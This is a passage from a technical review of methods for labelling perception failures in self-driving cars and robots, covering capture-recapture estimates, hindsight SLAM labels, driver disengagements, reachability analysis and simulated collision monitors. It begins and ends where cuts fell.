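The temporal cue found 493, or 33%, of the 1,509 misses that the stereo cue found. If it also found 33% of all misses, its 1,335 finds imply a total of 1,335 × 1,509 / 493, or about 4,090. Both cues would then have overlooked about 1,740 misses. Ramanagopal and colleagues did not make this estimate, which is calculated here from their counts, and there are good reasons not to trust it.

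Webster and Kemp also derive the expected number of overlooked items and its standard deviation σ:

X = (N_A − N_AB + 1)(N_B − N_AB + 1) / (N_AB − 2)

σ² = X · (N_A − 1)(N_B − 1) / ((N_AB − 2)(N_AB − 3)).

This gives 1,746 overlooked misses with a standard deviation of 121. The standard deviation may understate the uncertainty because it measures only chance variation and assumes that each miss is a separate event. The same car missed in ten consecutive frames counts here as ten misses. The formulas also assume that every find is real and that all items are equally easy to find.

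Nobody checked the 1,335 temporal finds and 1,509 stereo finds before counting them. If 10% of the temporal finds and 15% of the stereo finds were false, and no false find appeared in both sets, the estimate would fall by almost a quarter, to about 3,130.

The program can also fail to match the two cues' boxes for the same car, because it merged boxes only if their IoU was at least 0.7. For two boxes of equal size, a sideways offset of 18% of their width, or about 5 pixels for a car 30 pixels wide, is enough to bring the IoU below that. Drifting tracks and wrong disparities easily cause such offsets. If the true number of cars found by both cues were 700 instead of 493, the estimate would be 2,880.

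The two cues' successes are correlated because both cues rely on the same detector, and some cars are harder for it than others. Suppose there were 4,000 misses, half of them easy, where each cue succeeds 60% of the time, and half hard, where each succeeds 5% of the time. Each cue would find 1,300 misses, with 725 in common, and the formula would estimate a total of 2,330, which would include few of the hard misses.

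The counts by Cao and colleagues for camera and lidar detectors show how large this error can be, because human-drawn boxes provide the true total. Of the boxed objects, 8.6% were detected only by camera, 22.4% only by lidar and 37.8% by both. From these shares, capture–recapture estimates that both detectors missed 8.6 × 22.4 / 37.8, or 5%, but they actually missed 31%.

Statisticians can let the chance of being found vary with recorded traits, as *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) does for deaths in war. Accounting for distance, the obvious trait for a car, is not enough to correct the estimate. For objects more than 50 m away in the same data, the formula estimates that both detectors missed 4%, but they actually missed 58%.

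Dependence between the cues can also raise the estimate. A car that has just entered the picture has no track, so only the stereo cue can find it, which lowers the overlap. The simulated drives allow a direct test because the game engine records every car. There the two cues found 13,205 and 8,572 misses, with 2,637 in common, which gives an estimate of about 42,900 to compare with the true number. *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (Kryda, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) applies a related approach to the Waymo driving dataset. Its estimates came close to the sensors' true reliability, but the result was not robust to changes in the method's parameters.

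### Cars the detector never finds

Both cues need the detector to find the car at least once. If it misses a car in every frame from both cameras, there is no track to continue and no box to transfer to the other image, so the system does not flag the miss. Ramanagopal and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

This matters because misses are usually not independent from one frame to the next. Their causes, such as a van in front of the car or an unusual shape, usually last much longer than a frame, and the longer a cause lasts, the less likely the system is to detect the failure. If misses were independent, a detector that finds a car half the time would miss it ten times in a row in only about one in a thousand cases.

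In two tests, the share of objects that tracking missed varied widely with the scene. In *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles* (2026), a camera on a bicycle recorded 315 overtaking vehicles, and the tracking system missed only seven. Another vehicle hid four of them, and the detector found the other three too rarely or too late for a track to form. The overtaking vehicles passed close to the camera, which made them easier to track. *GateTrace* (2026) counted people crossing a line in dense crowds. Three trackers that shared one detector recovered 206 to 208 of 210 crossings by clearly visible people, but only 70 to 84 of 180 by people who were mostly hidden.

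Late detection is a milder version of the same problem. Ramanagopal and colleagues give the example of a car that pulls out of a driveway and goes undetected for ten frames, by which time a collision may already have happened. Their tracker runs forward in time, so it flags none of those ten frames, which last one second at 10 frames a second. When labels are made from a recording, the tracker could also run backwards from the first detection. *Sparse3DTrack* (2026) extends a few hand-made labels to a whole video by tracking each object forwards and backwards and merging the results.

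Some errors leave no gap in the track. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) reports the errors in lidar detections that remained after the researchers removed all those found by simple rules, such as the flicker rule, which flags an object that disappears for a moment and returns. Many of the remaining errors were boxes in the wrong place or with the wrong class in unbroken tracks, some with a confidence as high as 95%.

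The lack of a suspicion therefore doesn't show that perception succeeded. If a program labels every frame without a suspicion as a success, the most persistent failures enter the training data as examples of good perception. Ramanagopal and colleagues saw a similar problem in retraining the detector on its own mistakes, because training treats any region without a box as background. They left the problem for later work. *Sparse3DTrack* addresses it by identifying regions that may hold unlabelled objects and excluding them from training. Someone training a failure predictor could likewise label doubtful frames as unknown instead of successful, and exclude them.

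### What has changed since 2018

The tracker in *Failing to Learn* needed training on labelled sequences. *SAM2Auto* (Rocky and Wu, 2025) builds its tracker on SAM 2, a general video model that can follow almost any object, and needs no training on the dataset in question. It keeps an object's identity through gaps in detection, but still only after the object has first been detected. Such models also make mistakes. *When Trackers Fail* (2026) trains a second model to correct the newer SAM 3, including in frames where SAM 3 places a confident-looking box although the target is absent. A failure label made from such a box would mark a missed car where there was none.

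*AutoExpert* (2025) tracks objects in 3D instead of in the image, because image tracks broke when objects were hidden or changed appearance, and following an object around the vehicle would require matching it across cameras.

**Gaps that the system fills itself.** Current detectors still miss objects intermittently. *Albireo* (Taherin, Cano and colleagues, 2026) saves energy on small computers by skipping the detector on some frames. When the detector does run and loses a known object, the system inserts a box at the position predicted from the object's earlier movement, but only if the last real detection was confident and the gap is short. On BDD100K, this raised the average precision from 0.572–0.578 to 0.617, slightly above that of running the detector on every frame.

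The limit on the gap is necessary because the object may have left. In a test on people in *Smart Surveillance* (2024), continuing lost tracks for up to ten frames raised the recall of overlapping people from 42.8% to 56.7%, but it also raised false positives from 53 to 302. Counting every lost track as a missed object would add similar errors to the failure labels.

If a vehicle already fills short gaps in its detections, a brief miss by the detector is not a failure of the whole perception system. Labels from the temporal cue would then mostly mark errors that the system already corrects.

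The two lenses of a stereo camera see almost the same scene, so an object hidden from one is usually hidden from the other. *Unsupervised Multi-agent and Single-agent Perception from Cooperative Views* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses more distant viewpoints, from several vehicles that share their lidar scans. One detector works on the combined points and another on the points from a single vehicle. An object that only the combined detector finds becomes a training label for the single vehicle if enough of that vehicle's own laser points fall inside the object's box. This condition excludes objects the vehicle could not have seen. The added boxes are in effect a list of suspected misses, which can include cars that the single vehicle's detector never found. Collecting them requires at least two equipped vehicles near each other, with accurately known positions.

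**Altered copies of one image.** To check a detector without a second view, Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative Consensus Score*, alter an image in several ways, run the detector on each version, and measure how well the boxes agree. On KITTI and a set of everyday photographs, their score agreed with F1 and two other measures based on human labels in more than 90% of cases. This check still can't reveal an object that the detector misses in every version.

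The monitor in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann and Holzbach, 2026) compares the detector's internal features with those of a large general vision model and raises an alarm when the two diverge. It doesn't need an earlier detection of the object. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% without the monitor. The test used everyday photographs. The alarm applies to the whole image, whereas a track also shows where the missed object is.

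## Labels from later frames in visual localization

A program that tracks cars forward in time checks each new frame against older ones. A program that works on a recording can also use the frames that came later. A robot that has driven ten metres further usually has better data on the place it has just left, because its camera has since captured that place from other angles. Hindsight labelling takes the estimate that the base model made at time t and compares it with an estimate of the same moment made at a later time T, after more data has arrived:

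e(t) ≈ d( x̂(t | data up to t), x̂(t | data up to T) ), with T > t.

A robot's later estimate of a past moment serves as the reference for checking its earlier one, so in principle the robot needs no extra sensor to produce labels. Rabiee and Biswas build this into their general theory of failure predictors, and their main example is a robot that works out its own position from camera images. They assume that estimates of a past moment improve as data accumulates. This is reasonable, but an error that lasts for the whole recording, such as a wrong camera calibration, affects both estimates.

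### Reprojection error

Software can recover a camera's motion from its images alone. It picks out small distinctive spots, called features, in each image, such as the corner of a window frame, and finds them again in later images. When the camera moves sideways, nearby features shift more than distant ones. The software can use these shifts to estimate both the camera's position and orientation (its pose) and a map of where the features lie in space. This process is called simultaneous localization and mapping, or SLAM.

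Given a pose and a map point, the software can calculate where the point should appear in the image. The reprojection error ε is the difference between that pixel and the pixel where the software found the feature. With a focal length of 700 pixels, a point 10 m ahead and 1 m to the right should appear 70 pixels to the right of the image centre. If the software finds the feature 73 pixels to the right, the reprojection error is 3 pixels.

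SLAM keeps these errors small by choosing the poses and map points that minimise the sum of L(εᵀΣ⁻¹ε) over all features in all frames. Σ describes how precisely the software can locate a feature of a given size, and the loss function L limits the influence of very large errors. A feature on a reflection or on the edge of the robot's own shadow is far less reliable than one on a window frame, but all errors are usually assumed to come from the same distribution, wherever the feature lies.

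Rabiee and Biswas (2020), in *IV-SLAM*, trained a failure predictor that estimates the reprojection error a feature would have at each pixel. They used the stereo version of ORB-SLAM as the base model because it already discards bad matches at several stages, so the remaining failures are ones that careful engineering had not removed.

### From errors at single points to a map of the image

The labelling program works through a recorded drive as follows:

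1. It runs ORB-SLAM, which re-estimates earlier camera poses and map points as new images arrive.
2. For each frame, it compares the camera's pose with the pose from a second SLAM program that uses a lidar. If the two differ too much, it skips the frame.
3. For each feature in the remaining frames, it projects the re-estimated map point into the image and measures the reprojection error.
4. It converts the error into a cost, c = εᵀΣ⁻¹ε.
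5. It spreads the costs over the whole image by Gaussian process regression.
6. It trains a neural network to predict this cost map from the image.

Step 3 uses hindsight. The software's first estimate of the window corner's position was rough. Many frames later, the estimate is based on many views, and the software uses it to judge the newest match.

Step 5 is necessary because the network needs a target for every pixel, but features cover only a few spots. Gaussian process regression estimates the costs in between by assuming that nearby spots have similar costs, and it also gives the uncertainty of each estimate. With a single feature of cost c, the estimate at a distance of r pixels is k·c and its variance is 1 − k², where k = exp(−r²/2ℓ²) and ℓ controls how far the feature's influence reaches. With ℓ = 40, the variance is 0.22 at 20 pixels and almost 1 at 100 pixels.

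In this version, the estimated cost falls to zero far from any feature, which would mark those areas as perfectly reliable. A blank wall would then be labeled as good perception only because the software found no features there. Rabiee and Biswas avoid this by computing the training loss only where the uncertainty is below a threshold.

While the robot drives, ORB-SLAM takes fewer features from regions with high predicted cost and more from the others. It also adjusts the loss function L, which grows with the square of the error up to a limit and more slowly beyond it. The predictor multiplies this limit by (1 − c)/(1 + c), where c is the predicted cost, so a feature with a cost of 0.5 keeps a third of the normal limit and has less influence on the pose.

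### Fewer lost tracks on campus, no change on KITTI

Rabiee and Biswas tested the system on a wheeled robot that drove more than 7 km on a university campus, indoors and outdoors, and on more than 60 km of simulated driving in varied weather. They also used two public datasets, KITTI and EuRoC, the latter recorded by a small drone. A tracking failure occurs when the software finds too few matching features and has to restart.

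| Test data | Position error, with predictor | Position error, ORB-SLAM alone | Distance between failures, with predictor | Distance between failures, ORB-SLAM alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus robot | 5.85% | 9.20% | 621 m | 357 m |
| Simulated driving | 12.25% | 18.20% | 450 m | 313 m |
| EuRoC | 4.74% | 5.64% | one failure | one failure |
| KITTI | 0.77% | 0.77% | no failures | no failures |

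On the campus, the distance between failures rose by 74%, from 357 m to 621 m, but this figure is based on few failures. Even if the test drives had covered 7 km, there would have been about 20 failures at the shorter distance and 11 at the longer one, and the test set was only part of the recordings.

The position errors on the campus probably understate the benefit, because the program measures error only while the software is tracking. ORB-SLAM alone lost track more often, so its average leaves out more of the hardest stretches.

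On KITTI, the predictor raised or lowered the position error of individual drives by at most 0.07 percentage points. ORB-SLAM never lost track there, so the predictor had little to improve. The average improvement was larger on EuRoC, but 71% of it came from a single flight, on which the error fell from 14.86% to 7.85%. The error rose slightly on four of the eleven flights.

On two simulated drives, ORB-SLAM with the predictor lost track more often than ORB-SLAM alone. Rabiee and Biswas attribute this to fast turns, in which few features stay in view from one frame to the next. The predictor correctly rated the asphalt near the car as unreliable, but this did not help because the software discarded those features and found no replacements. ORB-SLAM alone kept them and continued tracking, with a large error.

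### What the lidar check removes

The lidar check in step 2 helps prevent reversed labels. Suppose the robot's own shadow supplies most of the features in an image. The shadow moves with the robot, so the pose that fits most features best is one in which the robot has hardly moved. The features on the shadow then have small reprojection errors, while those on the floor and walls have large ones. The cost map would train the network to rate shadows as reliable and walls as unreliable. This reversal is unlikely if the visual pose agrees with the lidar pose.

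The check computes d = δᵀS⁻¹δ, where δ is the difference between the two poses in three directions and three angles, and S is the covariance of the lidar pose. It discards the frame if d exceeds 12.6, which for six quantities would happen by chance 5% of the time. For example, if the lidar position had a standard deviation of 10 cm and everything else matched, the check would discard the frame if the poses differed by 36 cm in one direction.

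The lidar pose need not be very accurate for this purpose. Calculating the reprojection errors directly from it would require a more accurate pose, because with a focal length of 700 pixels an orientation error of half a degree shifts every feature by about 6 pixels. Rabiee and Biswas list their method's tolerance for a rough reference as an advantage.

The check also discards some good frames. Setting S to a lower bound on the lidar's covariance inflates d, so more than 5% of correct frames will fail the test. The 2020 version compares the camera's pose in the world, which drifts as the robot drives, so late frames may fail even if their features are fine. The 2023 version compares the movement between two frames, which avoids most of this problem.

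The filter may also remove the worst failures from the training data. This is an inference, because Rabiee and Biswas do not count the discarded frames or train a version without the check. It follows from the procedure, however: the frames with the largest errors in the visual pose are the ones that fail the test, so the network gets no labels for them. (How discarding samples biases a predictor in general is a separate question, taken up later.)

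For many causes of failure, the loss may be tolerable because the labels cover regions, not whole frames. A shadow in one corner of an otherwise easy image leaves the pose intact, so the network can still learn the effect of shadows from that corner. The trained predictor did assign high costs to shadows, reflections, lens flare and pedestrians. The loss may matter more for causes that degrade the whole image. Severe motion blur caused the one tracking failure on EuRoC, which occurred with and without the predictor. Heavily blurred frames are probably rare in the training data because such blur can also spoil the pose needed to label them.

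### Obstacles the robot reaches later

A later measurement can also come from another sensor. In *Learning Long-Range Perception Using Self-Supervision from Short-Range Sensors and Odometry*, Nava, Guzzi and colleagues (2019) used a small robot with a camera and five infrared sensors that detect obstacles within 5 to 10 cm in front of it. The infrared readings are easy to interpret. The camera shows obstacles further away, but its images are hard to interpret.

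The program labels each image for 31 positions straight ahead, from 0 to 30 cm in 1 cm steps. For each one, it searches the recording for a moment when the robot was close to that position, according to its wheel odometry, and copies the five infrared readings from that moment. For example, an infrared reading taken 20 cm further on shows whether there was an obstacle at that point in the earlier image. If the robot never came close enough to a position, that position's five labels are "unknown", and the training loss ignores them. Ninety minutes of driving in ten places produced 50,000 labelled images.

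Nava and colleagues trained a network to detect obstacles, but the same infrared readings could also label another model's failures. If the base model reports free space 20 cm ahead and the infrared sensor later detects an obstacle there, the earlier output was a failure. Glare in the camera image would not affect the infrared reading in the same way, so the model and the reference should fail together less often than if the reference came from a later frame of the same camera.

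The labels exist only for places the robot went, which biases them. A robot in normal use turns away when its base model reports an obstacle, so it never reaches the spot where the sensor could show the report was false. Later readings would therefore reveal missed obstacles but leave most false alarms unlabelled. An obstacle 10 cm ahead also blocks the way to the position 20 cm ahead, so the label for that position stays unknown.

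Nava and colleagues reduced such gaps by having the robot back off 30 cm when it met an obstacle and approach again from each of five directions. A small robot can do this at walking pace without damage, but a car cannot drive up to a pedestrian to check a detection.

### Offline labels for driving logs

A program that works on a driving log can combine all the views that the car's lidar had of another vehicle. Qi, Zhou and colleagues at the self-driving company Waymo built such a system to draw boxes around road users automatically (*Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences*, 2021). In a comparison, its boxes were about as accurate as those drawn by human annotators.

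*DetZero* (2023) describes a system that did better than the average human annotator on five Waymo recordings. The comparison favours the system, because it had the whole sequence while the annotators relabelled single frames. The reference boxes also came from people who had worked with several frames, so the result partly measures the value of the extra frames.

To turn these boxes into failure labels, a program can run the car's own detector on the same log and compare each frame with the offline result. Ahuja, Sai Sudhakar and colleagues (2026), in *MotionSync*, make this especially easy, because their system keeps both estimates. A tracker first processes the log as it would on the road, using only past frames. A second program then goes backwards through the recording and corrects each estimate with what came after it:

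x̂(k | all) = x̂(k | up to k) + A · ( x̂(k+1 | all) − x̂(k+1 | up to k) ).

Suppose the tracker put a car at 20.0 m and predicted 21.0 m for the next frame, but the best estimate for that next frame using the whole recording is 21.6 m. With A = 0.5, the program corrects the first estimate by half of the 0.6 m difference, to 20.3 m. In hindsight, the tracker's error was 0.3 m. A is large when the original estimate was uncertain compared with how unpredictably the car moves.

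Ahuja and colleagues used the corrected tracks to train a detector, and compared them with human labels on the Waymo data:

| Human labels | Automatic labels for the rest | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | none needed | 67.4% |
| 50% | corrected tracks | 66.6% |
| 25% | corrected tracks | 65.3% |
| 10% | corrected tracks | 62.4% |
| 10% | uncorrected tracks | 59.1% |
| 10% | none | 53.6% |

The backward pass accounts for 3.3 points at the 10% level, well above the 0.3-point variation between training runs. With a quarter of the human labels, the detector came within about two points of its score with full human labelling. When Ahuja and colleagues instead re-fitted the tracker on its own uncorrected output, it performed worse than without re-fitting. Re-fitting it on the corrected tracks achieved 73% of the gain from human labels, though the differences in that test were only about one point.

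Labels that are good enough for training may not be accurate enough to serve as a reference. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection* (Finkbeiner, Buettner and colleagues, 2026) labelled lidar recordings from a bicycle in Munich with several detectors trained on data recorded from cars, and linked the detections across frames. Measured against 1,854 human-checked boxes, the automatic labels reached an mAP of 63.9%, with 79.6% for vehicles, 60.2% for cyclists and 51.7% for pedestrians. The main error was missed objects. The annotator produced the reference boxes by correcting the automatic ones, which probably inflates these scores.

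Four detectors fine-tuned on the automatic labels reached 71.8% to 77.2%, all better than the labels themselves. Using the same labels as the reference for these detectors would therefore count some correct detections as failures, as happens when lidar is the reference for a strong camera detector.

### Objects that moved, vanished or never came close

Labeling from later frames works best for stationary objects, because for a moving object the program must also estimate where it was at each moment. *VRSO* (2024) reconstructs traffic signs and similar objects from a whole clip of camera images. In some examples its boxes fitted the signs better than Waymo's human labels, which had missed one sign. It takes about 4.9 minutes of computing per clip, or 95 hours for all 1,150 clips.

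In *BeyondSight*, Papais, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder this is. They extended the nuScenes labels to road users that had disappeared from all sensors, for example behind a truck. If the object appeared again, the program fitted a smooth path between the two sightings. If not, it predicted how the object would have continued. To test the method, they deleted parts of tracks where the object had been visible, reconstructed them, and compared the results with the original boxes.

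| Reconstructed objects | Mean position error | Within 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Seen again later | 0.24 m | 96% |
| Not seen again | 0.56 m | 90% |
| Unseen for up to 2 s | 0.14 m | 97% |
| Unseen for 2–4 s | 0.52 m | 89% |
| Unseen for 4–6 s | 1.11 m | 84% |
| Stationary | 0.05 m | 100% |
| Moving straight ahead | 1.09 m | 79% |
| Turning | 0.85 m | 87% |

With an error threshold of 1 m, a base model that perfectly located every object moving straight ahead would still receive failure labels for 21% of those objects. The method's real errors may be larger because it assumes roughly continuous motion, but drivers and pedestrians can stop or turn while out of sight.

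Later sightings were also rarely available. Of about 130,000 reconstructed positions, only 11,000 lay between two sightings, and the rest were predictions past the last sighting. This is probably partly because the nuScenes annotators had already filled many gaps by hand.

It is unclear whether these cases should count as failures. Papais and colleagues found that about 30% of the road users in nuScenes return no lidar or radar points at a given moment. If a later frame shows that a pedestrian was standing behind a van, the base model missed a person who did not appear in its input. A predictor trained on such labels would learn to raise an alarm wherever something could be hidden. That may be useful to a planner, but it is no longer a prediction of perception errors. Papais and colleagues record how they obtained each box, so a program can leave these objects out.

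Later frames also improve some quantities more than others. *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (2024) measured how steady a detector's boxes were from frame to frame before and after offline refinement. The overall score rose from 89.90 to 93.38. Position and size improved most. Heading improved least, and only for objects more than 50 m away, so hindsight labels would be of little use for finding heading errors on nearby objects.

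Later frames help most with labelling a distant object if the recording car gets closer to it. The recording car never gets closer to a vehicle that stays 300 m ahead at the same speed, and a vehicle that turns off the road may be visible for only a second. Narasimhan, Vhavle and colleagues (2026), in *AevaScenes*, met this problem when they labelled lidar recordings out to 400 m. Beyond 200 m, objects returned only about 13 to 15 laser points each, other vehicles often hid them, and the tracks were short. They judged their offline software too unreliable at that range, so they had people label all the selected recordings from scratch and used a detector only afterwards to find boxes that needed a second look.

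## Labels from driver interventions and closed-loop failures

Failure labels taken from the outcome of the task require no second sensor or human-drawn boxes. However, they apply to the whole system, so they do not distinguish a bad plan from a missed pedestrian.

### Ten seconds before a takeover

When a company tests an automated car on public roads, a safety driver sits at the wheel. A disengagement happens when the automated system stops driving, either because the driver takes over or because the car's own checks hand back control, for example when its confidence in the detected objects is too low. Kuhn (2022), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, used disengagements as failure labels for BMW prototypes that drove in and around Munich for six months. The safety driver is already required, so the labels add almost no cost.

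Kuhn built the training set as follows:

1. From the recordings, he extracted 2,549 disengagements and kept the 10 seconds before each one as a failure sequence.
2. He drew the same number of 10-second sequences at random from undisturbed driving and labelled them as successes.
3. He cut each sequence into overlapping samples of 3 seconds, which gives 71 samples per sequence at 10 measurements a second.
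4. Each sample took the label of its sequence.

The 10-second limit is a compromise, because at 50 km/h the car covers almost 140 m in that time, and the cause of a takeover may still be out of sight at the start. A sample that ends seven seconds before the takeover counts as a failure even if the pedestrian who caused it has not yet appeared. Kuhn accepts that this makes some disengagements impossible to predict.

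The set also mixes failures from manual takeovers and automatic disengagements. Manual takeovers happen in scenes where the car would have kept driving, so they include failures that its own checks missed. A predictor trained on automatic disengagements partly learns to anticipate rules that the car already applies.

### What the plans and the camera images reveal

Kuhn trained one network for each of three inputs. The first used the car's speed, steering angle, accelerations and turning rate. The second used the car's planned path for the next three seconds, updated ten times a second. The third used differences between camera images taken a second apart, which highlight whatever has moved. A combined version averaged the three networks' failure probabilities. These tests used a slightly larger set with 2,624 disengagements, and half of the test sequences were failures.

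| Input | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Motion of the car | 78.8% | 0.852 |
| Planned paths | 79.6% | 0.872 |
| Camera images | 85.1% | 0.915 |
| All three | 89.1% | 0.956 |

The combined predictor still recognised more than 86% of the failures seven seconds before a disengagement, with a false positive rate below 15%. Two methods that don't learn from recorded failures did much worse in an earlier round of tests. Comparing the car's steering with that of a second network gave an AUROC of 0.578, and using the spread among five steering networks gave 0.635.

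The planned paths were more useful than the car's motion for predicting a disengagement more than three seconds ahead, and slightly less useful within three seconds. Kuhn's measure of how sharply the planned path bends stayed near 25 degrees in undisturbed driving and was above 45 degrees in the last four seconds before a disengagement. A car can drive straight while it keeps changing its plan, so problems can appear in the plan before they appear in the car's motion.

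These accuracies were measured on a test set with equal numbers of failures and successes. Suppose a car disengages once an hour. The 10 seconds before each disengagement then make up 0.28% of the driving time, and with a recall of 86% and a false positive rate of 15%, the precision is 1.6%. The alarm would be on for about nine minutes in an hour without a disengagement.

Choosing the successes at random also makes the task easier. The network that used the car's motion had learned to associate low speed with failure. The undisturbed sequences it misjudged had about half the average speed of those it judged correctly, and many of its errors were in left turns. Random stretches of driving are often on open roads, while takeovers probably cluster at junctions and roadworks. If the successes came from drives through the same junctions without a takeover, the predictor would have to learn what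 went wrong there instead of what a junction looks like.

### Every starting position on a simulated runway

In a simulator, researchers don't have to wait for failures to happen. Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, labelled images for a small aircraft taxiing along a runway at 5 m/s. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading deviation. A simple controller then steers the aircraft towards the centreline. A failure occurs when the aircraft leaves the runway.

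Their labels come from reachability analysis, which finds all the states from which a system ends in failure. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the edge of the runway, counted as negative outside it. If the aircraft starts in state x and its own controller steers, the smallest distance over the next 8 seconds is

V(x) = min l(state at time t), for t between 0 and 8 s.

The states with V(x) ≤ 0 form the backward reachable tube. An image taken from a state inside the tube is a failure, and any other image is a success.

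The calculation requires the steering command in every state, but no formula describes what the camera would see there. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) had solved this by taking the images from a simulator. Gupta and colleagues applied the method in four steps:

1. They laid a grid over the sideways position, the position along the runway and the heading, with 101 values each, or about a million states.
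2. For each state, a flight simulator rendered the image, and the network and controller turned it into a steering command.
3. A solver computed the tube from these commands.
4. A program drew 20,000 random states, rendered their images and labelled each one by whether its state lay inside the tube.

They repeated this for three runways, at 9 a.m. and 9 p.m., under clear and overcast skies. The twelve tubes required about 12 million rendered images and gave 240,000 labelled ones without manual labelling.

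They then trained an image classifier on these labels and tested it on the three training runways and at two new airports at 5 p.m., a time of day not in its training data. Recall ranged from 90% to 97% and accuracy from 90% to 98%, with the lowest values at San Francisco, one of the new airports. The classifier had learned that painted runway markings can mislead the network, which confuses them with the centreline. It had also learned that some positions near the edge are dangerous by day but not at night, when the runway lights help the network.

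Most of its mistakes were near the boundary of the tube, where two almost identical images can have opposite labels. It also did badly on a runway with yellow lines, which none of the training runways had.

When the classifier raised an alarm, a fallback reduced the aircraft's speed by 0.01 m/s per image. On one test runway, this shrank the tube from 25.75% of the states to 18.24%. The braking is gentle, because at the 25 images a second that the system can process, the aircraft loses 0.25 m/s every second. After eight seconds of constant alarm, it is still rolling at 3 m/s. Harder braking would presumably have prevented failures from more starting states.

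The method works because this aircraft has only three state variables. With five variables, a grid of the same fineness has more than 10 billion points, and each point needs an image. Describing a street with other road users takes far more than five variables.

### Errors that matter to the task

Gupta and colleagues also labelled the same states in the usual way, by whether the network's error exceeded a threshold. The two sets of labels disagreed in both directions. The aircraft stayed on the runway from some states where the network made large errors, and drifted off from others where the error was small. Changing the threshold did not remove the mismatch. An ensemble of five networks did not help either, because in some states all five agreed on a wrong estimate.

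Driving simulations also show that a larger error does not always mean a worse outcome. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) measured the distance between a model's planned paths and a human driver's. The median distance was 1.2 m in runs that ended in a collision and 2.0 m in runs that the model completed. A label based on this distance would have favoured the runs that crashed.

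Outcome labels leave out the many errors that have no effect, such as a missed parked car far from the vehicle's route. The forest drone's plan-agreement labels also leave out some of these errors, since they count only errors that change how a path is judged, but they don't show whether the drone would have hit anything.

### Learning from few failures

Waiting for failures is slow. BMW's test fleet needed months to record about 2,500 disengagements, and a single delivery robot would record far fewer.

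The competence-aware planner described earlier, which predicts perception errors first and navigation failures from them, is a response to this problem. Rabiee and colleagues write the split as

p(f | z) = ∫ p(f | φ) p(φ | z) dφ,

where z is the camera image, φ the features of likely perception errors in it, and f a navigation failure. Only the first factor needs real navigation failures, because the second learns from depth-camera labels.

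The labels for the first factor come from a time window, as in Kuhn's work. When an operator signals a failure, a program takes the image patches that the perception model marked as doubtful in the preceding moments and labels them with the class of that failure. A failure is catastrophic if the robot can't finish its task even with help, as in a collision, and non-catastrophic if the robot needs help to continue, as when it is stuck behind an obstacle that does not exist. The classes describe severity, so nobody has to list the possible causes in advance.

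In an unfamiliar simulated environment, the model recognised more than 70% of the failures in each class. Most of its errors were on failures whose causes looked very different from the training examples. A real robot using the model completed all 20 trips on one floor of a building, compared with 16 for a planner that only recorded where it had failed.

The planner keeps a failure probability for every stretch of corridor and updates it after each pass:

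lₜ = logit p(f | zₜ) + lₜ₋₁ − l₀,

where logit p = log(p / (1 − p)), lₜ is the logit of the failure probability after pass t, and l₀ is its starting value. Suppose that value corresponds to 1% and the model outputs 30% on each of two passes. After the first pass the probability is 30%, and after the second it is 95%. This is correct if the two images are independent evidence. If the robot has seen the same shiny floor twice from nearly the same spot, they are not, and the planner becomes far too certain.

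### Crashing on purpose

Researchers can also produce as many collisions as they need by running more simulations. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) connected Baidu's Apollo software to the CARLA driving simulator and kept Apollo's own perception, including its errors. It simulated a motorway where cars cut in and a junction without protected turns. A frame counts as unsafe if a collision follows within 3 seconds. Even in these situations, which were chosen because they are dangerous, unsafe frames made up only 4% of the motorway training data and 17% of the junction data.

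Their monitor reads the last five frames of messages between Apollo's modules, which cover detected obstacles, predicted movements, the planned path and the control commands. After six hours of randomly generated runs per situation, they trained a first version and then used its errors to choose which runs to simulate next. A run's score is the average of |ŷ − y| over its frames, where ŷ is the predicted risk and y the label. If runs with similar settings had high or very uneven scores, the program usually tried more settings nearby. Otherwise it tended to pick new ones at random. It retrained the monitor after every 20 runs.

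The table compares six more hours of this search with six hours of two alternatives. Recall is measured with each cutoff set to give a 5% false positive rate on validation data.

| Training data | Motorway, recall | Motorway, AUROC | Junction, recall | Junction, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 48.9% | 0.774 | 64.8% | 0.918 |
| More random runs | 42.6% | 0.735 | 69.5% | 0.936 |
| Search for collisions | 39.9% | 0.723 | 65.8% | 0.925 |
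| Search for the monitor's errors | 56.4% | 0.800 | 75.0% | 0.943 |

On the motorway, adding more data of the other two kinds made the monitor worse. A search for collisions can keep finding crashes that the monitor already predicts, and training on those improves it little.

The results for whole runs are less impressive. The first version warned before all 25 motorway collisions in the test set, at a median of 4.2 seconds ahead. But it also raised an alarm in 42 of the 50 collision-free runs, so only 37.3% of the runs with an alarm ended in a collision. The 3-second label counts any frame more than 3 seconds before a crash as safe, so more than half of the 25 first warnings came on frames labelled safe. Some of these may have been early recognition and others false alarms that happened to precede a crash.

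End-to-end planners turn camera images into a driving path with a single network, so a monitor has no messages between modules to read. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, used the network's internal features for other road users, the car itself and the map. They ran three planners on 220 simulated routes and labelled a frame as positive if a collision, a red-light or stop-sign violation, or a departure from the route followed within 2 seconds. They trained each planner's monitor on that planner's own failures.

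For one planner, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.833, compared with 0.715 for a score based on how much recent plans and controls had changed. At a false positive rate of 5%, both warned before only about half of the events (49.7% and 50.5%). The monitor warned 0.70 seconds ahead on average, compared with 0.63 seconds for the other score, with missed events counted as zero. Among only the events each one caught, the averages were about 1.4 and 1.3 seconds.

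A monitor may not need the internal features. Advani and colleagues predicted large path errors of one of these planners better from its speed, driving command and planned path than from its internal features. A fair test for collisions would be to train a second monitor on those signals with the same labels.

### Perception, the planner or the driver

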